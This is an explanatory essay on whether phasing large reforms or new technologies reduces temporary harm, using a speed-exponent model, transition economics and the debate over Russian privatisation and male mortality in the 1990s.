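# Temporary harm during large reforms and new technologies, and when phasing prevents it

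## How to measure temporary harm, and when going slower reduces it

A hospital that replaces its paper charts with computers may eventually make fewer mistakes, but give more patients the wrong drug during the months its nurses spend learning the new system. Many large reforms and new technologies make conditions worse before they make them better, and some people lose their health, their work or their lives in the meantime. The people in charge usually have some choice about the pace. A one-step change, which economists call a "big bang", happens everywhere at once, while a phased transition goes in planned stages, by place, group, function or permitted use. Most people's instinct is to go in stages, which can prevent the temporary harm or merely prolong it, depending on the case.

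Temporary harm can be measured by plotting harm per year against time, in whatever unit fits the case, such as deaths, medication errors, or lost years of earnings. A harm spike is a temporary rise in that curve above its pre-change level while the change is under way. Total harm is the area under the curve from the start of the change until conditions settle. It includes the harm the old arrangement keeps causing while people wait for the new one, which planners who worry only about the disruption tend to leave out. When two plans settle at different dates, a fair comparison measures total harm for both up to the same end date.

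*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), a book on machines far more capable than people, distinguishes two kinds of risk. State risk comes from being in a situation, so it grows with the time spent there. For example, the longer a soldier keeps his head above the parapet, the more likely a sniper is to hit him. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from changing from one situation to another and ends when the change is over. His example is a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective-altruism discussion site EA Forum, credits Bostrom with the distinction but notes some earlier mentions. A revision of the entry also lists chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, as a source.

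These writers had human extinction in mind, but their definitions fit ordinary harm just as well. Illegible handwriting on paper charts is a state risk, and the week the computers go live carries a transition risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes step risks as spikes during or just after a single risky event. That description suits gradual reforms less well. Selling off a country's factories takes years, and the number of years matters a good deal.

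"Limiting the harm" can mean keeping the peak low, keeping the total low, or leaving no group worse off. People switch between these meanings in the middle of an argument. The peak matters most when too much harm at once could overwhelm a hospital with a fixed number of beds or bring down a government. The total is the natural measure for anyone who thinks an injury counts the same whenever it happens. A plan can keep both low and still put nearly all of its harm on one town or one trade. Phasing itself creates such differences, because the people in the first stage use the new system before its faults are fixed, and the people in the last stage live longest with the old one.

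### Speed and total harm

Suppose a change has size D, in units that suit it (districts converted, firms sold), and proceeds at a speed of v units a year. It lasts D/v years. Suppose also that the change itself causes c·v^ζ units of harm a year. Here c is the yearly harm at speed 1, and ζ (zeta) is the speed exponent, which sets how steeply harm per year rises with speed. Yearly harm times the number of years gives

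c·v^ζ × D/v = c·D·v^(ζ−1).

Doubling the speed multiplies this total by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is ½, the total falls by about 29%. If ζ is 1, the total stays the same, because harm occurs at twice the rate for half as long. If ζ is 2, the total doubles.

The result comes from *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), a theoretical paper on whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more likely. In section 4, the hazard rate (the probability of catastrophe per unit of time) rises with the pace of technological development to the power ζ. If policy does not respond, acceleration lowers cumulative risk when ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged when ζ equals 1, and raises it when ζ is above 1. A planner who spends more on safety as danger grows can shift that threshold. Applying the formula to medication errors or lost jobs extends their work. The algebra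 still holds because total harm is also the area under a curve, but the paper treats ζ as a free parameter and gives no guidance on its value for a reform.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner interpret the size of ζ as depending on whether several new technologies are more dangerous when they arrive together than when they arrive one after another. Bostrom's minefield fits ζ = 1 if each metre is equally dangerous at any pace. So does the "Russian roulette" model that the economist Charles Jones published in 2016, in which each new technology is one pull of the trigger and its timing doesn't affect the risk. An exponent above 1 fits cases where going faster overloads people or institutions. For example, a training team that can support one ward through its first week cannot support four at once, and a town that can find new work for fifty people a month may be unable to do so for five hundred. An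 exponent below 1 fits disruption that is much the same each day however fast the work goes, such as a road closure that inconveniences the same drivers every day until the work is finished.

The analysis so far leaves out the harm that the old arrangement keeps doing until the reform is complete. In an invented example, a reform has to reach 12 districts (D = 12). The old arrangement causes 400 units of harm a year until the reform is complete and none afterwards. For the change itself, c = 100 and ζ = 2.

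| Speed (districts a year) | Duration (years) | Old harm per year | Harm of the change per year | Both, per year | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 6 | 400 | 400 | 800 | 4,800 |
| 4 | 3 | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

The middle speed does the least total harm, 4,800 units, but its peak is 800 units a year, against 500 on the slowest path. A planner who chooses the slowest path for its lower peak therefore accepts 1,200 more units of total harm. The slowest and fastest paths do the same total harm, but the fastest path's peak is four times as high, so anyone who cares even slightly about the peak should prefer the slowest path to the fastest. Never starting causes 400 units of harm a year indefinitely, which matches the middle path's total after twelve years and keeps growing.

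If s is the yearly harm of the old arrangement, total harm is D·(s/v + c·v^(ζ−1)). For ζ above 1, the first term falls with speed and the second rises, and the total is lowest when the change's own yearly harm, c·v^ζ, equals s/(ζ−1). With ζ = 2, this is the speed at which the change does as much harm per year as the old arrangement. For ζ of 1 or less, going faster always lowers the total, as long as the old arrangement does any harm.

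The best speed depends on how much harm occurs while the reform is partly complete. Suppose mixing old and new is dangerous because staff must work under two sets of rules, and this adds 500 units of harm a year for as long as the mixture lasts. This state risk raises s from 400 to 900, and the best speed rises from 2 districts a year to 3. Now suppose instead that the mixture adds no danger and each district stops suffering the old harm as soon as its own changeover is finished. The old arrangement then causes an average of 200 units of harm a year, speeds of 1 and 2 districts a year both produce a total of 3,600 units, and the best speed drops to about 1.4. Staging is therefore much more attractive when each stage brings its own relief than when nobody benefits until the last stage is finished.

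Total harm also changes very little near its minimum. If the hospitals in the original illustration could not cope with more than 650 units of harm a year, the planner would have to hold the speed to about 1.6, which would raise the total from 4,800 to roughly 4,930, an increase of under 3%. Lowering the peak further, to 500, would put the total a quarter above its minimum.

People who live through a fast change can mistake higher yearly harm for higher total harm. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show this with a simpler model, in which risk depends only on the level of technology. In this model, a leap forward cannot raise the cumulative risk, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level. It can still bring dangerous years closer and raise the risk per year, so it will look reckless to the people alive at the time. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether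 risky growth is an "illusion" in this sense. They concede that concern for the short term can still be a reason to slow down. This is the same distinction between peak and total harm, applied to generations instead of districts.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, if all the risk comes from the act of change, complete stagnation is the safest path, because a process that has stopped never reaches its later dangers. This holds even where ζ is below 1 and going slowly is worse than going fast. But if any risky technology already exists, the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero and possibly high, according to the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper. In the illustration, likewise, the best speed is zero when s is zero and 2 when s is 400.

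Slowing a change down is also different from delaying its start. Bostrom thought the pace of large-scale development matters mainly because it affects how ready humanity is when a dangerous step arrives. In the illustration, a year of waiting causes 400 units of harm, and the change itself, at speed 2, causes 2,400. A year of preparation therefore reduces total harm only if it cuts the harm of the change by more than a sixth. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* makes the same comparison for superintelligent AI. Its author guesses that a year of safety research would reduce the risk by about one percentage point, while natural hazards such as asteroids add about 0.0001% a year. If those hazards were the only other danger, waiting would clearly be better, but other new technologies could reverse that result.

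How much a delay reduces harm depends on what improves during it. Some protections improve over time regardless of the project, for instance when researchers elsewhere are working on a treatment. Others improve only through use, so waiting doesn't help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an extreme case of the first kind, in which safety tools improve on a fixed timetable while technology advances faster. Speeding up only the technology can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. Their general result in favour of speed assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together, which is rarely true of real projects.

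### What a planner can change besides speed

Sequencing, the order in which the parts of a change happen, can lower total harm without slowing anything. The parts that make the others safer should come first, such as building homes and clinics before closing a hospital. Bostrom argued that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology because it would reduce the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not reduce the dangers of superintelligence. If nanotechnology came first, people would face its dangers at full strength and then those of superintelligence as well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research. The weakness of sequencing is that the protective part often costs money and the harmful part often saves it, so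 a government that runs short halfway may carry out only the harmful part.

Running the old and new systems side by side gives people something to fall back on. A ward that keeps its paper charts for a month can still treat patients when the computers fail. In the formula, this lowers c, the harm that each unit of change causes. But it also prolongs the old system and its harm, and staff who may already be at their limit have to do some work twice. It isn't possible where the two systems cannot share the same space.

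A trial is a small first stage, and a gate is a condition the trial must meet before the next stage begins. The condition is set in advance because a team that has spent two years on a project will find reasons to call almost any result good enough. Gates work well against common harms and poorly against rare ones. Three hundred uses without a failure are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate of one in a hundred. Ord told Andy Fitch, in an interview about *The Precipice*, that pinning down a one-percent risk might take a thousand tries and ten failures, and that trial and error is not available for catastrophes with no second chance. Small trials can also miss harm that comes from overload, as the speed exponent shows. One district with the whole support team to itself will do well, but that is poor evidence about what happens when the team has to cover six.

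The same budget should include extra protection during the change, and the cost of that protection depends on the pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that monitoring wastewater for new diseases guards against every risky experiment under way at the time, while safety equipment has to be bought separately for each laboratory. When protection is shared, as with wastewater monitoring, there is a case for concentrating the dangerous work in a short, heavily guarded period.

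Compensation serves the aim of leaving no group worse off by moving losses from the people who suffered them to people who can bear them better. It can nearly make up for lost wages, but it cannot help people who died. Somebody has to identify the losers first, which is easy when they worked at one factory and hard when prices rose for everyone. Economists also care about compensation because it can affect whether a reform survives politically.

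Being able to reverse a change limits how much harm a mistake can do. This ability is most valuable early on, and it declines as people forget the old procedures and sell the old equipment. Preserving it costs money that looks wasted if all goes well. Reversing also causes transition harm of its own. If the planner in the illustration gives up halfway at speed 2, the change has already caused 1,200 units of harm for no lasting benefit, and a second attempt must go through the early districts again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a global example, in which a shock returns the world to its condition in 1924. This might lower the risk for a while, but people would then have to get through the nuclear standoffs a second time.

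If c varies between parts of a change, the least harmful plan goes slowly through the dangerous parts, where c is high, and quickly through the rest. With ζ = 2, it goes half as fast where c is four times as high. A single national timetable doesn't allow for these differences, but a set of gates can approximate the least harmful plan even if nobody knows c beforehand.

### Attributing a spike

A harm spike is a rise in harm above its level before the change. It is easy to measure, but it does not show that the change caused the rise. Showing that requires knowing how much harm would have occurred without the change, which nobody can observe. The problem is worse for large reforms because governments usually attempt them during other upheavals, such as a debt crisis, the aftermath of a lost war or the collapse of a trading bloc, any of which can kill people even without a reform.

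A mistake on this point leads to wrong advice about speed. Suppose two countries carry out the reform in the illustration, one at speed 1 and the other at speed 2. Yearly harm rises from 400 to 500 in the first country and from 400 to 800 in the second. Doubling the speed appears to quadruple the extra yearly harm, from 100 to 400, so the exponent appears to be 2 and going faster appears to increase total harm. But suppose a recession in the second country caused 200 of its 400 extra units. The reform then caused 100 extra units a year in the first country and 200 in the second, so the exponent is 1 and going faster added nothing to the reform's total harm. The conclusion therefore depends on the estimate of how much harm the recession caused.

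Records can also mislead. A new computer system may log errors that nobody wrote down on paper, so recorded harm can rise while actual harm falls. A collapsing state may stop counting its dead properly. Studies may also end too soon to capture late harm, such as when a man loses his job at fifty and drinks himself to death at fifty-eight.

The best remedy is to compare places that changed at different times or speeds. Phasing helps with this whether or not it reduces overload, because while the first districts change, the others show roughly what would have happened anyway. A one-step change leaves no such group, so analysts have to use other countries or the earlier trend. The comparison still fails if the first districts were unusual, as they often are, since planners like to start where the managers are keen and the buildings are new. Choosing the order by lot would solve that problem,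 but not the problem of spillovers. For example, workers who lose their jobs in a reformed district may look for work in the one next door, which increases the harm in the district being used for comparison.

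## Theories of why the middle of a reform can be worse than its start

Comparing early districts with late ones can show that a reform caused a spike in harm, but choosing a better pace also requires knowing why harm rose. Some causes are reasons to slow down, while others are reasons to get through the middle quickly. Much of the theory dates from the 1990s, when about thirty socialist countries began replacing central planning with markets. Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, recalls that economists had no theory of such a transition when the Berlin Wall fell and did not foresee the huge drop in output after governments freed prices.

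### Limited absorption

Workers who lose their jobs in old firms need new firms to hire them, and new firms take time to grow. Aghion and Blanchard (1994), in *On the Speed of Transition in Central Europe*, modelled this problem with Poland in mind. In their model, restructuring a state firm makes it more productive but puts some of its workers out of a job. Private firms hire more when they earn more per worker. Moderate unemployment helps them by holding wages down, but high unemployment hurts them because the government has to tax people still in work to pay unemployment benefits.

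Private firms create H jobs a year, as a share of the labour force:

H = a · U/(U + ca) · (y − rc − b/(1 − U)).

Here U is the unemployment rate, y is output per private worker, b is the benefit paid to each unemployed person and r is the interest rate. The constant a measures how strongly hiring responds to profit, and c measures how much better off a worker is with a private job than without one. With invented values (y = 1, b = 0.5, r = 0.05, a = 0.1, c = 1), hiring rises with unemployment and then falls:

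| Unemployment | Private hiring per year (share of labour force) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 17.5% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 0.9% |

With these values, if restructuring puts more than 2.2% of the labour force out of work each year, unemployment keeps rising until taxes make private firms unprofitable and they close. At 2% a year, unemployment settles at about 10%, provided it started below roughly 26%.

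Extra speed increases total harm even well below that limit. Displacing 1.4% a year leads to 5% unemployment, and displacing 2% leads to 10%. The faster programme takes about 70% as long, but twice as many people are out of work while it lasts, so total years of unemployment rise by about 40%. The doubling of unemployment implies a speed exponent of roughly 2.

Expectations can also make the reform fail. If firms fear high unemployment and a political backlash, they don't invest, and unemployment rises as they feared. In the model, the government can remove this danger by promising to suspend restructuring once unemployment passes a set level, because investors then no longer need to fear a collapse. Going slower does not remove it. The promise works only if the old firms can survive the wait. If they decay in the meantime, Aghion and Blanchard warn, going too slowly can also make the transition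 fail.

In Poland, output fell by 18% between 1989 and 1991, and unemployment reached about 16% by the end of 1993. Only 2.3% of the unemployed found work in a given month of 1992, against 25% in the United States. The coalition that had introduced the reforms lost the 1993 election, which Aghion and Blanchard blame largely on unemployment. The first job losses came from freed prices, tight money and the collapse of trade with other socialist countries. Fast restructuring did not cause the unemployment, because hardly any restructuring had happened. Workers' councils could veto the sale of their firms, and after the first job losses they often had good reason to, because there were so few jobs elsewhere. By the end of 1993 the government had privatised only a quarter of its 8,000 firms. Poland is therefore better evidence that unemployment stalls reform than that restructuring too fast destroys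 the private sector.

In a comment printed with Aghion and Blanchard's paper, the economist Patrick Kehoe objected that output per worker rises in their model but fell sharply in Poland. The model therefore explains the lost jobs but doesn't explain a large part of the lost output. Kehoe also described a simpler economy, without workers' councils or market distortions, in which searching for a new job takes time. Even a planner who cared equally about everyone would choose a temporary recession in that economy, so a dip doesn't prove that the pace of a reform was wrong.

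*The Optimal Speed of Transition* presents a second model, without such frictions, in which closing state firms too quickly can still slow the growth of private ones, because the closures make people poorer and leave less to invest. This danger is greatest early on, which favours closing state firms slowly at first and faster as the private sector grows.

### Missing complements

Some reforms have parts that only work together. Suppose a polluting factory is the only seller of a product. It can sell Q units at a price of 20 − Q, and each unit costs 4 to make and causes 6 in pollution damage. The factory sells only 8 units to keep its price up, which also limits the pollution. The government can break up the monopoly, tax the pollution at 6 per unit, or do both. Society's net benefit is what the product is worth to buyers, minus production costs and pollution damage.

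| Policy | Units sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 48 |
| Break-up only | 16 | 32 |
| Tax only | 5 | 37.5 |
| Both | 10 | 50 |

Introducing competition and a pollution tax together makes people better off, but either one alone makes them worse off. If only competition is introduced, pollution doubles. A firm without competition already sells too little, and the tax alone makes it sell even less.

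Lipsey and Lancaster proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if something prevents an economy from meeting one condition for efficiency, meeting the remaining conditions is in general no longer the best policy. Removing one distortion while others remain may therefore lower welfare. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article critical of the theory, points out that adding a distortion may even raise welfare. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the theorem's mathematics from its economic interpretation and applies it to fields outside economics. A hospital that computerises its prescriptions but not its pharmacy may be worse off than one that does neither.

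This kind of harm is a state risk, because it lasts until the missing part is in place. That is a reason to introduce linked parts together, or at least close together. But the theorem shows only that a partial reform isn't guaranteed to help, and many partial reforms do help. The theorem also weakens the case for a one-step plan, since a government that changes everything it can will still leave in place whatever it failed to notice or had no power to change.

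### Uncertainty

Some reforms are mistakes, and this may become clear only after they take effect. In *The design of reform packages under uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) analysed a government that chooses the speed and order of its reforms without knowing how they will turn out. Reforming in stages lets the government stop if the first step goes badly.

Suppose a reform will yield either +10 or −12 a year for ten years, with equal odds. Committing to all ten years is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 120 = −10 on average, so a government that cannot reverse the reform should not start it. If the government can instead try the reform for a year and reverse it at a loss of 5 if it fails, success still yields 100 but failure loses only 12 + 5 = 17. The reform is then worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 17 = 41.5 on average, so the option to reverse it makes it worth trying.

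The trial has to be informative. If first-year results are right only 70% of the time, the value falls to 11.8, because the government sometimes abandons a good reform or keeps a bad one. If they are right less than about 58% of the time, it is better not to start. The trial is also not worth running if reversal costs more than 88.

Trying out part of a reform costs more when the complements it needs to work well are missing. Suppose the government introduces only half of the reform in the first year. This costs 20 in either case, but the government still learns whether the full reform would succeed. The trial is then worth 22.5. Introducing both halves at once is worth slightly more, 24, even though undoing them would cost 40, eight times as much as undoing the trial.

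Along these lines, Polterovich (2012) argues in *Reform Design* that stages are better when the first step is informative, when doing one part alone causes little loss, and when reversal is costly. The last condition makes sense when reversing a full reform costs much more than reversing its first stage, because the government saves money by finding out early. In the example, by contrast, costly reversal lowers the value of a trial. When the parts depend strongly on each other, a one-step change can be better.

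Dewatripont and Roland add that stages may encourage investment, because firms have less to gain from holding back until the outcome is clear.

### Politics

Voters live through the hardship of a reform before they see its benefits. Adam Przeworski, in *Democracy and the Market* (1991), described this hardship as a "valley of transition" that a country has to cross. Voters may support a harsh programme at first because they expect to be better off later, then turn against it as prices and unemployment rise. The government then slows the reform or loses office, and a later government tries again. Przeworski still expected radical programmes, which cause more hardship, to get further than gradual ones under democracy.

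Voters can also reject a reform that would benefit most of them, as *Resistance to Reform* (1991) by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik explains. In an invented example with 100 workers, 40 know that a reform will bring them 10 each. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 10 each and 40 will lose 8 each, but nobody knows in advance which of them will gain. Each of the 60 therefore expects to lose 2 on average, and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40, even though 60 workers would have gained and the net gain would have been 280. If the government had imposed the reform, the 60 winners would have found out that they gained and voted to keep it.

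This seems to favor acting before anyone can object, but a pilot or a promise of compensation might also work. A pilot can show people where they would end up, and the total gain of 280 is enough to compensate the losers.

Joel Hellman argued in *Winners Take All* (1998) that the main obstacle to reform in post-communist countries was the people who gained from it early, rather than those it hurt. When a government frees some prices and controls others, well-connected traders can buy at the controlled price and sell at the free one. Managers who have taken over their firms may not want courts that protect outside shareholders. These people profit from the half-finished reform and have the money to block the rest. Hellman found that governments facing frequent elections and short terms tended to carry reform further than governments secure in office, the reverse of what one would expect if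 angry voters were the main obstacle. But competitive elections were also more common in Central Europe, where people hoped to join the European Union. Roland thinks this prospect made the costs of reform easier to accept, so elections may explain less of the difference.

In Dewatripont and Roland's models, reformers can build support among voters by starting with the popular parts of a reform. If the parts are complementary and the early ones go well, voters must then choose between continuing and losing what they have gained. Starting with the painful parts risks a backlash before anyone has benefited. Putting the popular parts first does little about Hellman's early winners, because reformers need to remove their privileges before they become powerful enough to defend them.

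### Learning and reorganisation

A new system can be better than the old one and still perform worse until people know how to use it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a "productivity J-curve" for technologies with many uses, such as computers. Firms that adopt them have to retrain staff and redesign their work processes. This takes time and money, but official statistics count little of the result as output. Measured productivity therefore falls or lags at first and rises later, when the investment increases output.

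Part of this early dip is an accounting effect, because the statistics omit the value of the better procedures a firm may spend a year developing. The J-curve fits medication errors only as an analogy, because a nurse who misreads a new screen and gives the wrong dose has done real harm.

Kristina McElheran and co-authors tested the idea on American manufacturers in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted industrial AI lost productivity and profit in the short run, with the largest losses at older firms. About a third of the losses at older plants came from abandoning structured management practices, which suggests that firms can avoid some of the losses. Earlier adopters that survived later grew faster, but this result excludes firms that failed, so it overstates how well the average adopter did. The data predate the spread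 of language models and do not measure the welfare of workers whom the adopters let go.

If every firm or ward has to learn for itself, phasing in the change over more years spreads out the harm without reducing the total. Phasing reduces total harm only if later adopters learn from earlier ones or each stage gets better support.

### The case for doing everything at once

Advocates of rapid reform rely on several of these mechanisms. Complementary parts of a reform may do harm when introduced separately, as the monopoly example shows. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny argued in 1992 that freeing only some prices could reduce production.

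Credibility is another reason for speed. A manager who expects subsidies to return will wait for them and put off painful changes, and a long timetable gives every threatened group a date to organise around. If the government changes everything at once and makes it hard to undo, managers no longer benefit from waiting. But Aghion and Blanchard's model shows that flexibility can also reassure investors, and Roland argues that a promise to end subsidies becomes credible only when institutions penalise the government for breaking it.

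Political openings may be short. After a regime collapses, people may tolerate measures that they would reject a year later. The reversal example shows when this justifies committing to a reform without a trial. If the government is 90% sure that its reform is good, committing is worth 78 and a one-year trial 88.3. But committing is better if there is more than about a 12% chance that opponents will use the trial period to kill a good reform. If the reform is equally likely to be good or bad, no such risk can justify committing, because even certain cancellation after a year is better than being stuck with the gamble. Reformers in a hurry tend to be very sure of their reforms, but the argument for acting quickly depends heavily on how sure they have reason to be.

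Partial reform may also get stuck, as Hellman's early winners suggest. Roland objects that this is inconsistent with the claim that reforms are strongly complementary, because if half a reform works badly, the country will have to go forward or back. But both arguments can be right, since a half-finished reform can be bad for the country and very good for the people with the power to preserve it. Speed does not guarantee a result worth preserving. A fast reform can also create powerful winners, and if it goes wrong, the irreversibility that was meant to protect it makes the mistake hard to undo.

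*Radicalism versus Gradualism* (Iwasaki and Suzuki, 2014) surveyed 137 studies of post-communist transition and classed 95 as favouring gradual reform, 29 as favouring rapid reform and 13 as neutral. This count measures opinion among economists, and some gradualists wanted a slower pace while others mainly wanted a different order of reforms. Several of the statistical studies support faster reform. Jeffrey Sachs, comparing 25 countries in 1995, and Martha de Melo and colleagues, comparing 28, both found that countries that had liberalised further or faster had grown more. However, countries that started in better shape may have found it easier both to liberalise and to grow. Iwasaki and Suzuki see no clear difference in economic performance between countries that reformed gradually and those that reformed rapidly.

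Roland thinks the evidence favours gradualism, and Polterovich quotes the Hungarian economist János Kornai, who wrote in 2006 that most experts had come to agree. But Roland also reports little disagreement about using shock therapy to stop inflation where politics allows it. A government can stabilise its currency in a few months and still take ten years to sell its factories, and the arguments for speed are much stronger for stabilisation than for privatisation.

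### What one should observe

The explanations would leave different traces in the record:

| Explanation | What one should observe |
|---|---|
| Limited absorption | Harm per year rises more than in proportion to the number of people or places changing at once, and eases when the pace slows. |
| Missing complements | Harm appears where one part is in place without its partner and falls soon after the partner arrives. |
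| Uncertainty | Similar reforms have very different results, and total harm is lower where governments can detect and reverse failures early. |
| Voter backlash | Reform slows or reverses when elections fall near the worst point. |
| Early winners | Reform stops partway, while a small group profits from the gap between old and new rules and lobbies to keep it. |
| Learning | Each firm or hospital does worse after its own start date, however many others are changing, and then recovers. |

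Limited absorption and learning are easy to confuse as explanations because both predict a temporary drop in performance. The best test is to look at a hospital that changes over when no others do. If errors rise there as much as in hospitals that changed at the same time as many others, a slower national timetable will not prevent them, though better training might. If errors rise only when many hospitals change together, the timetable is causing them.

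## Rapid privatisation and deaths in Russia and its neighbours

On 2 January 1992, a week after the Soviet Union dissolved, the Russian government freed most prices. Later that year it began giving citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state firms, and let managers and workers acquire large stakes in the firms where they worked. Thousands of large firms left state ownership within about two years.

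Over the same period Russians began dying at a much higher rate. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2012), in *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, report that the crude death rate (deaths per thousand people, not adjusted for age) rose by about 40%, from 11 in 1990 to nearly 15.5 in 1994. Working-age men suffered most. The death rate of men aged 35 to 44 rose by 74% between 1989 and 1994, and male life expectancy fell by nearly seven years, to 57.6.

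Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues (2021), in *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?*, point out that infant mortality fell and cancer deaths held steady while deaths from heart disease and drinking climbed. Faulty records, pollution or failing hospitals would not produce that pattern.

The total number of deaths is much less certain. *Mortality in Transition* (Irdam, King and colleagues, 2016) estimates 7 million premature deaths across the post-communist countries in the first half of the 1990s, while UNICEF estimated 3.26 million in Eastern Europe over the whole decade. Such totals depend heavily on what one assumes the death rate would otherwise have been. It is also hard to say when conditions settled, because Russia's death rate fell after 1994, then rose again and by 2003 had passed its 1994 peak.

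### The case against mass privatisation

Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, blamed mass privatisation in particular among the reforms. They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across post-communist Europe and the former Soviet Union from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as having carried out mass privatisation if it moved at least a quarter of its large state firms into private hands within two years, using vouchers and giveaways to managers and workers. To separate the effect of privatisation from that of the other reforms, they controlled for the freeing of prices and trade, changes in income, starting conditions and other possible causes of early death.

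Death rates among these men rose by 12.8% with mass privatisation (95% confidence interval 7.9% to 17.7%). When Stuckler and colleagues used privatisation indices from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) instead, the increase was 7.8%. Male unemployment rose by 56% with mass privatisation, so job loss is a plausible link between privatisation and the deaths. Membership of social organisations seemed to protect people. Where more than 45% of the population belonged to at least one, death rates rose by only 3.4%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

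The study covered about 24 economies. A column published by CEPR, a network of economists, questioned whether national figures are suitable for studying the link between ownership and deaths. Earle and Gehlbach (2010) reported in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* that they could not reproduce the result. They summarised their checks in a letter to the *Lancet*, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010). The letter covers only the former Soviet Union because Stuckler and colleagues had found no positive correlation in Central and Eastern Europe.

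Earle and Gehlbach made three changes. They recoded the mass privatisation variable because the original coding did not match its published description. They also allowed one or two years for privatisation to affect death rates, and gave each country its own long-term mortality trend. Any one change weakened the correlation substantially, and any two removed it. With a two-year lag and separate country trends, privatisation appeared to lower death rates. In a separate analysis of Russian regions, they found no evidence that privatisation had raised mortality in the early 1990s and little support for unemployment as the link between them.

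The coding correction is hard to dispute. The lag is more debatable. New owners rarely dismiss most of the workforce immediately, but a man can drink himself to death within months of losing his job. Separate trends can absorb part of a real effect when the data cover only fourteen years. Still, if reasonable choices like these can reverse the sign of the result, national data cannot settle the question.

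In *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?*, Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski used the same data, reported further problems with it and also rejected the claim. Gerry told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the original study had ignored diseases caused by communist-era pollution, but the steady cancer rate suggests that pollution mattered little. Earle told RFE/RL that Soviet death rates had started rising in 1985 and 1986, but Russia's fell sharply in those years.

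In *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist mortality?* (2010), Stuckler, King and McKee replied that critics had misrepresented basic mortality data. They also complained of "gratuitously offensive" letters from leading advocates of privatisation. They defended their result again in 2012. By then, settling the dispute required better data, and King and McKee joined a project that collected such data.

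### Twenty factory towns

Many Soviet towns depended on a single factory for jobs, and often for housing, clinics and nurseries too. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compared 20 such towns in European Russia, each with 5,000 to 100,000 people. In ten of them, at least 90% of the main firm's shares left state ownership within two consecutive years between 1992 and 1998. In the other ten, less than half of the shares did in any two consecutive years. The researchers left out towns in between to maximise the contrast.

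They paired the towns by propensity score matching. They estimated how likely each town was to privatise fast, given its characteristics, then paired each fast town with the slow town whose estimated likelihood was closest. Irdam and colleagues list eight characteristics: the death rate, population, the share of dependants, wages, the number of doctors, living space, deaths from alcohol poisoning and air pollution. The wage data are from 1992 and the rest are from 1991.

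No existing records linked deaths in these towns to people's jobs and habits, so the researchers asked surviving relatives. In the winter of 2014–15, interviewers followed random routes through each town, called at every fourth household, and asked people about their parents and two eldest siblings. They also asked women about their first husband or long-term partner, because asking about current partners would have missed men who died young. The demographer William Brass had devised this method of surveying relatives for countries without reliable registers of births and deaths. The 13,932 usable interviews provided information on 12,086 men and 7,081 women who were aged 20 to 69 in 1992 and lived in the towns for most of the 1990s.

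By the end of 1998, 10.6% of the men in the fast towns had died, compared with 9.3% in the slow towns. The table shows how much higher death rates were in the fast towns after adjusting for age, education and occupation, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Period | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–98 | 17% (5 to 31) | 17% (−3 to 42) |
| Five years from the start of privatisation | 21% (8 to 37) | 24% (1 to 51) |
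| 1999–2006 | 18% (8 to 30) | 13% (−3 to 32) |

The estimates for women are similar but less certain, because far fewer women died.

Two checks support a real effect. Death rates in the two groups of towns did not differ between 1985 and 1991, before privatisation, or among relatives who had spent much of the 1990s elsewhere. The gap after 1998 also suggests that slow privatisation did not merely spread the same deaths over more years. If it had, the slow towns should eventually have caught up, but by 2006 they had not.

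The study's main weakness is its small number of towns. It covers thousands of men but only 20 main employers, and when Azarova and colleagues allowed for chance differences between towns, the interval for men widened to 1% to 36%. They argue that the speed of privatisation was a political choice unrelated to health, but fast towns may have differed from slow ones in ways that the eight characteristics missed. Some factories in the slow towns may also have remained largely state-owned, in which case the study partly compares more privatisation with less, rather than fast with slow. Relatives had to remember events from 20 years earlier, and people who moved away are missing. King also co-authored every study described here that supports the privatisation claim, so the studies do not independently confirm one another.

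### Deaths postponed by the anti-alcohol campaign

Bhattacharya and colleagues begin their explanation well before the reforms. In May 1985, soon after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, the Soviet government launched its strictest anti-alcohol campaign since the prohibition of 1919–25. Within a year it cut the production of vodka and other spirits by 30–40%. It raised prices by about a quarter in 1985 and again in 1986, banned shops from selling vodka before 2 p.m. on working days, and fined people who were drunk at work at least a week's average wage. Official sales fell by more than half between 1984 and 1988. Russians distilled more at home, but not enough to make up the difference. The campaign was unpopular and cost the state a lot of revenue, so the Communist Party ended it in October 1988, though vodka production did not recover fully until 1993.

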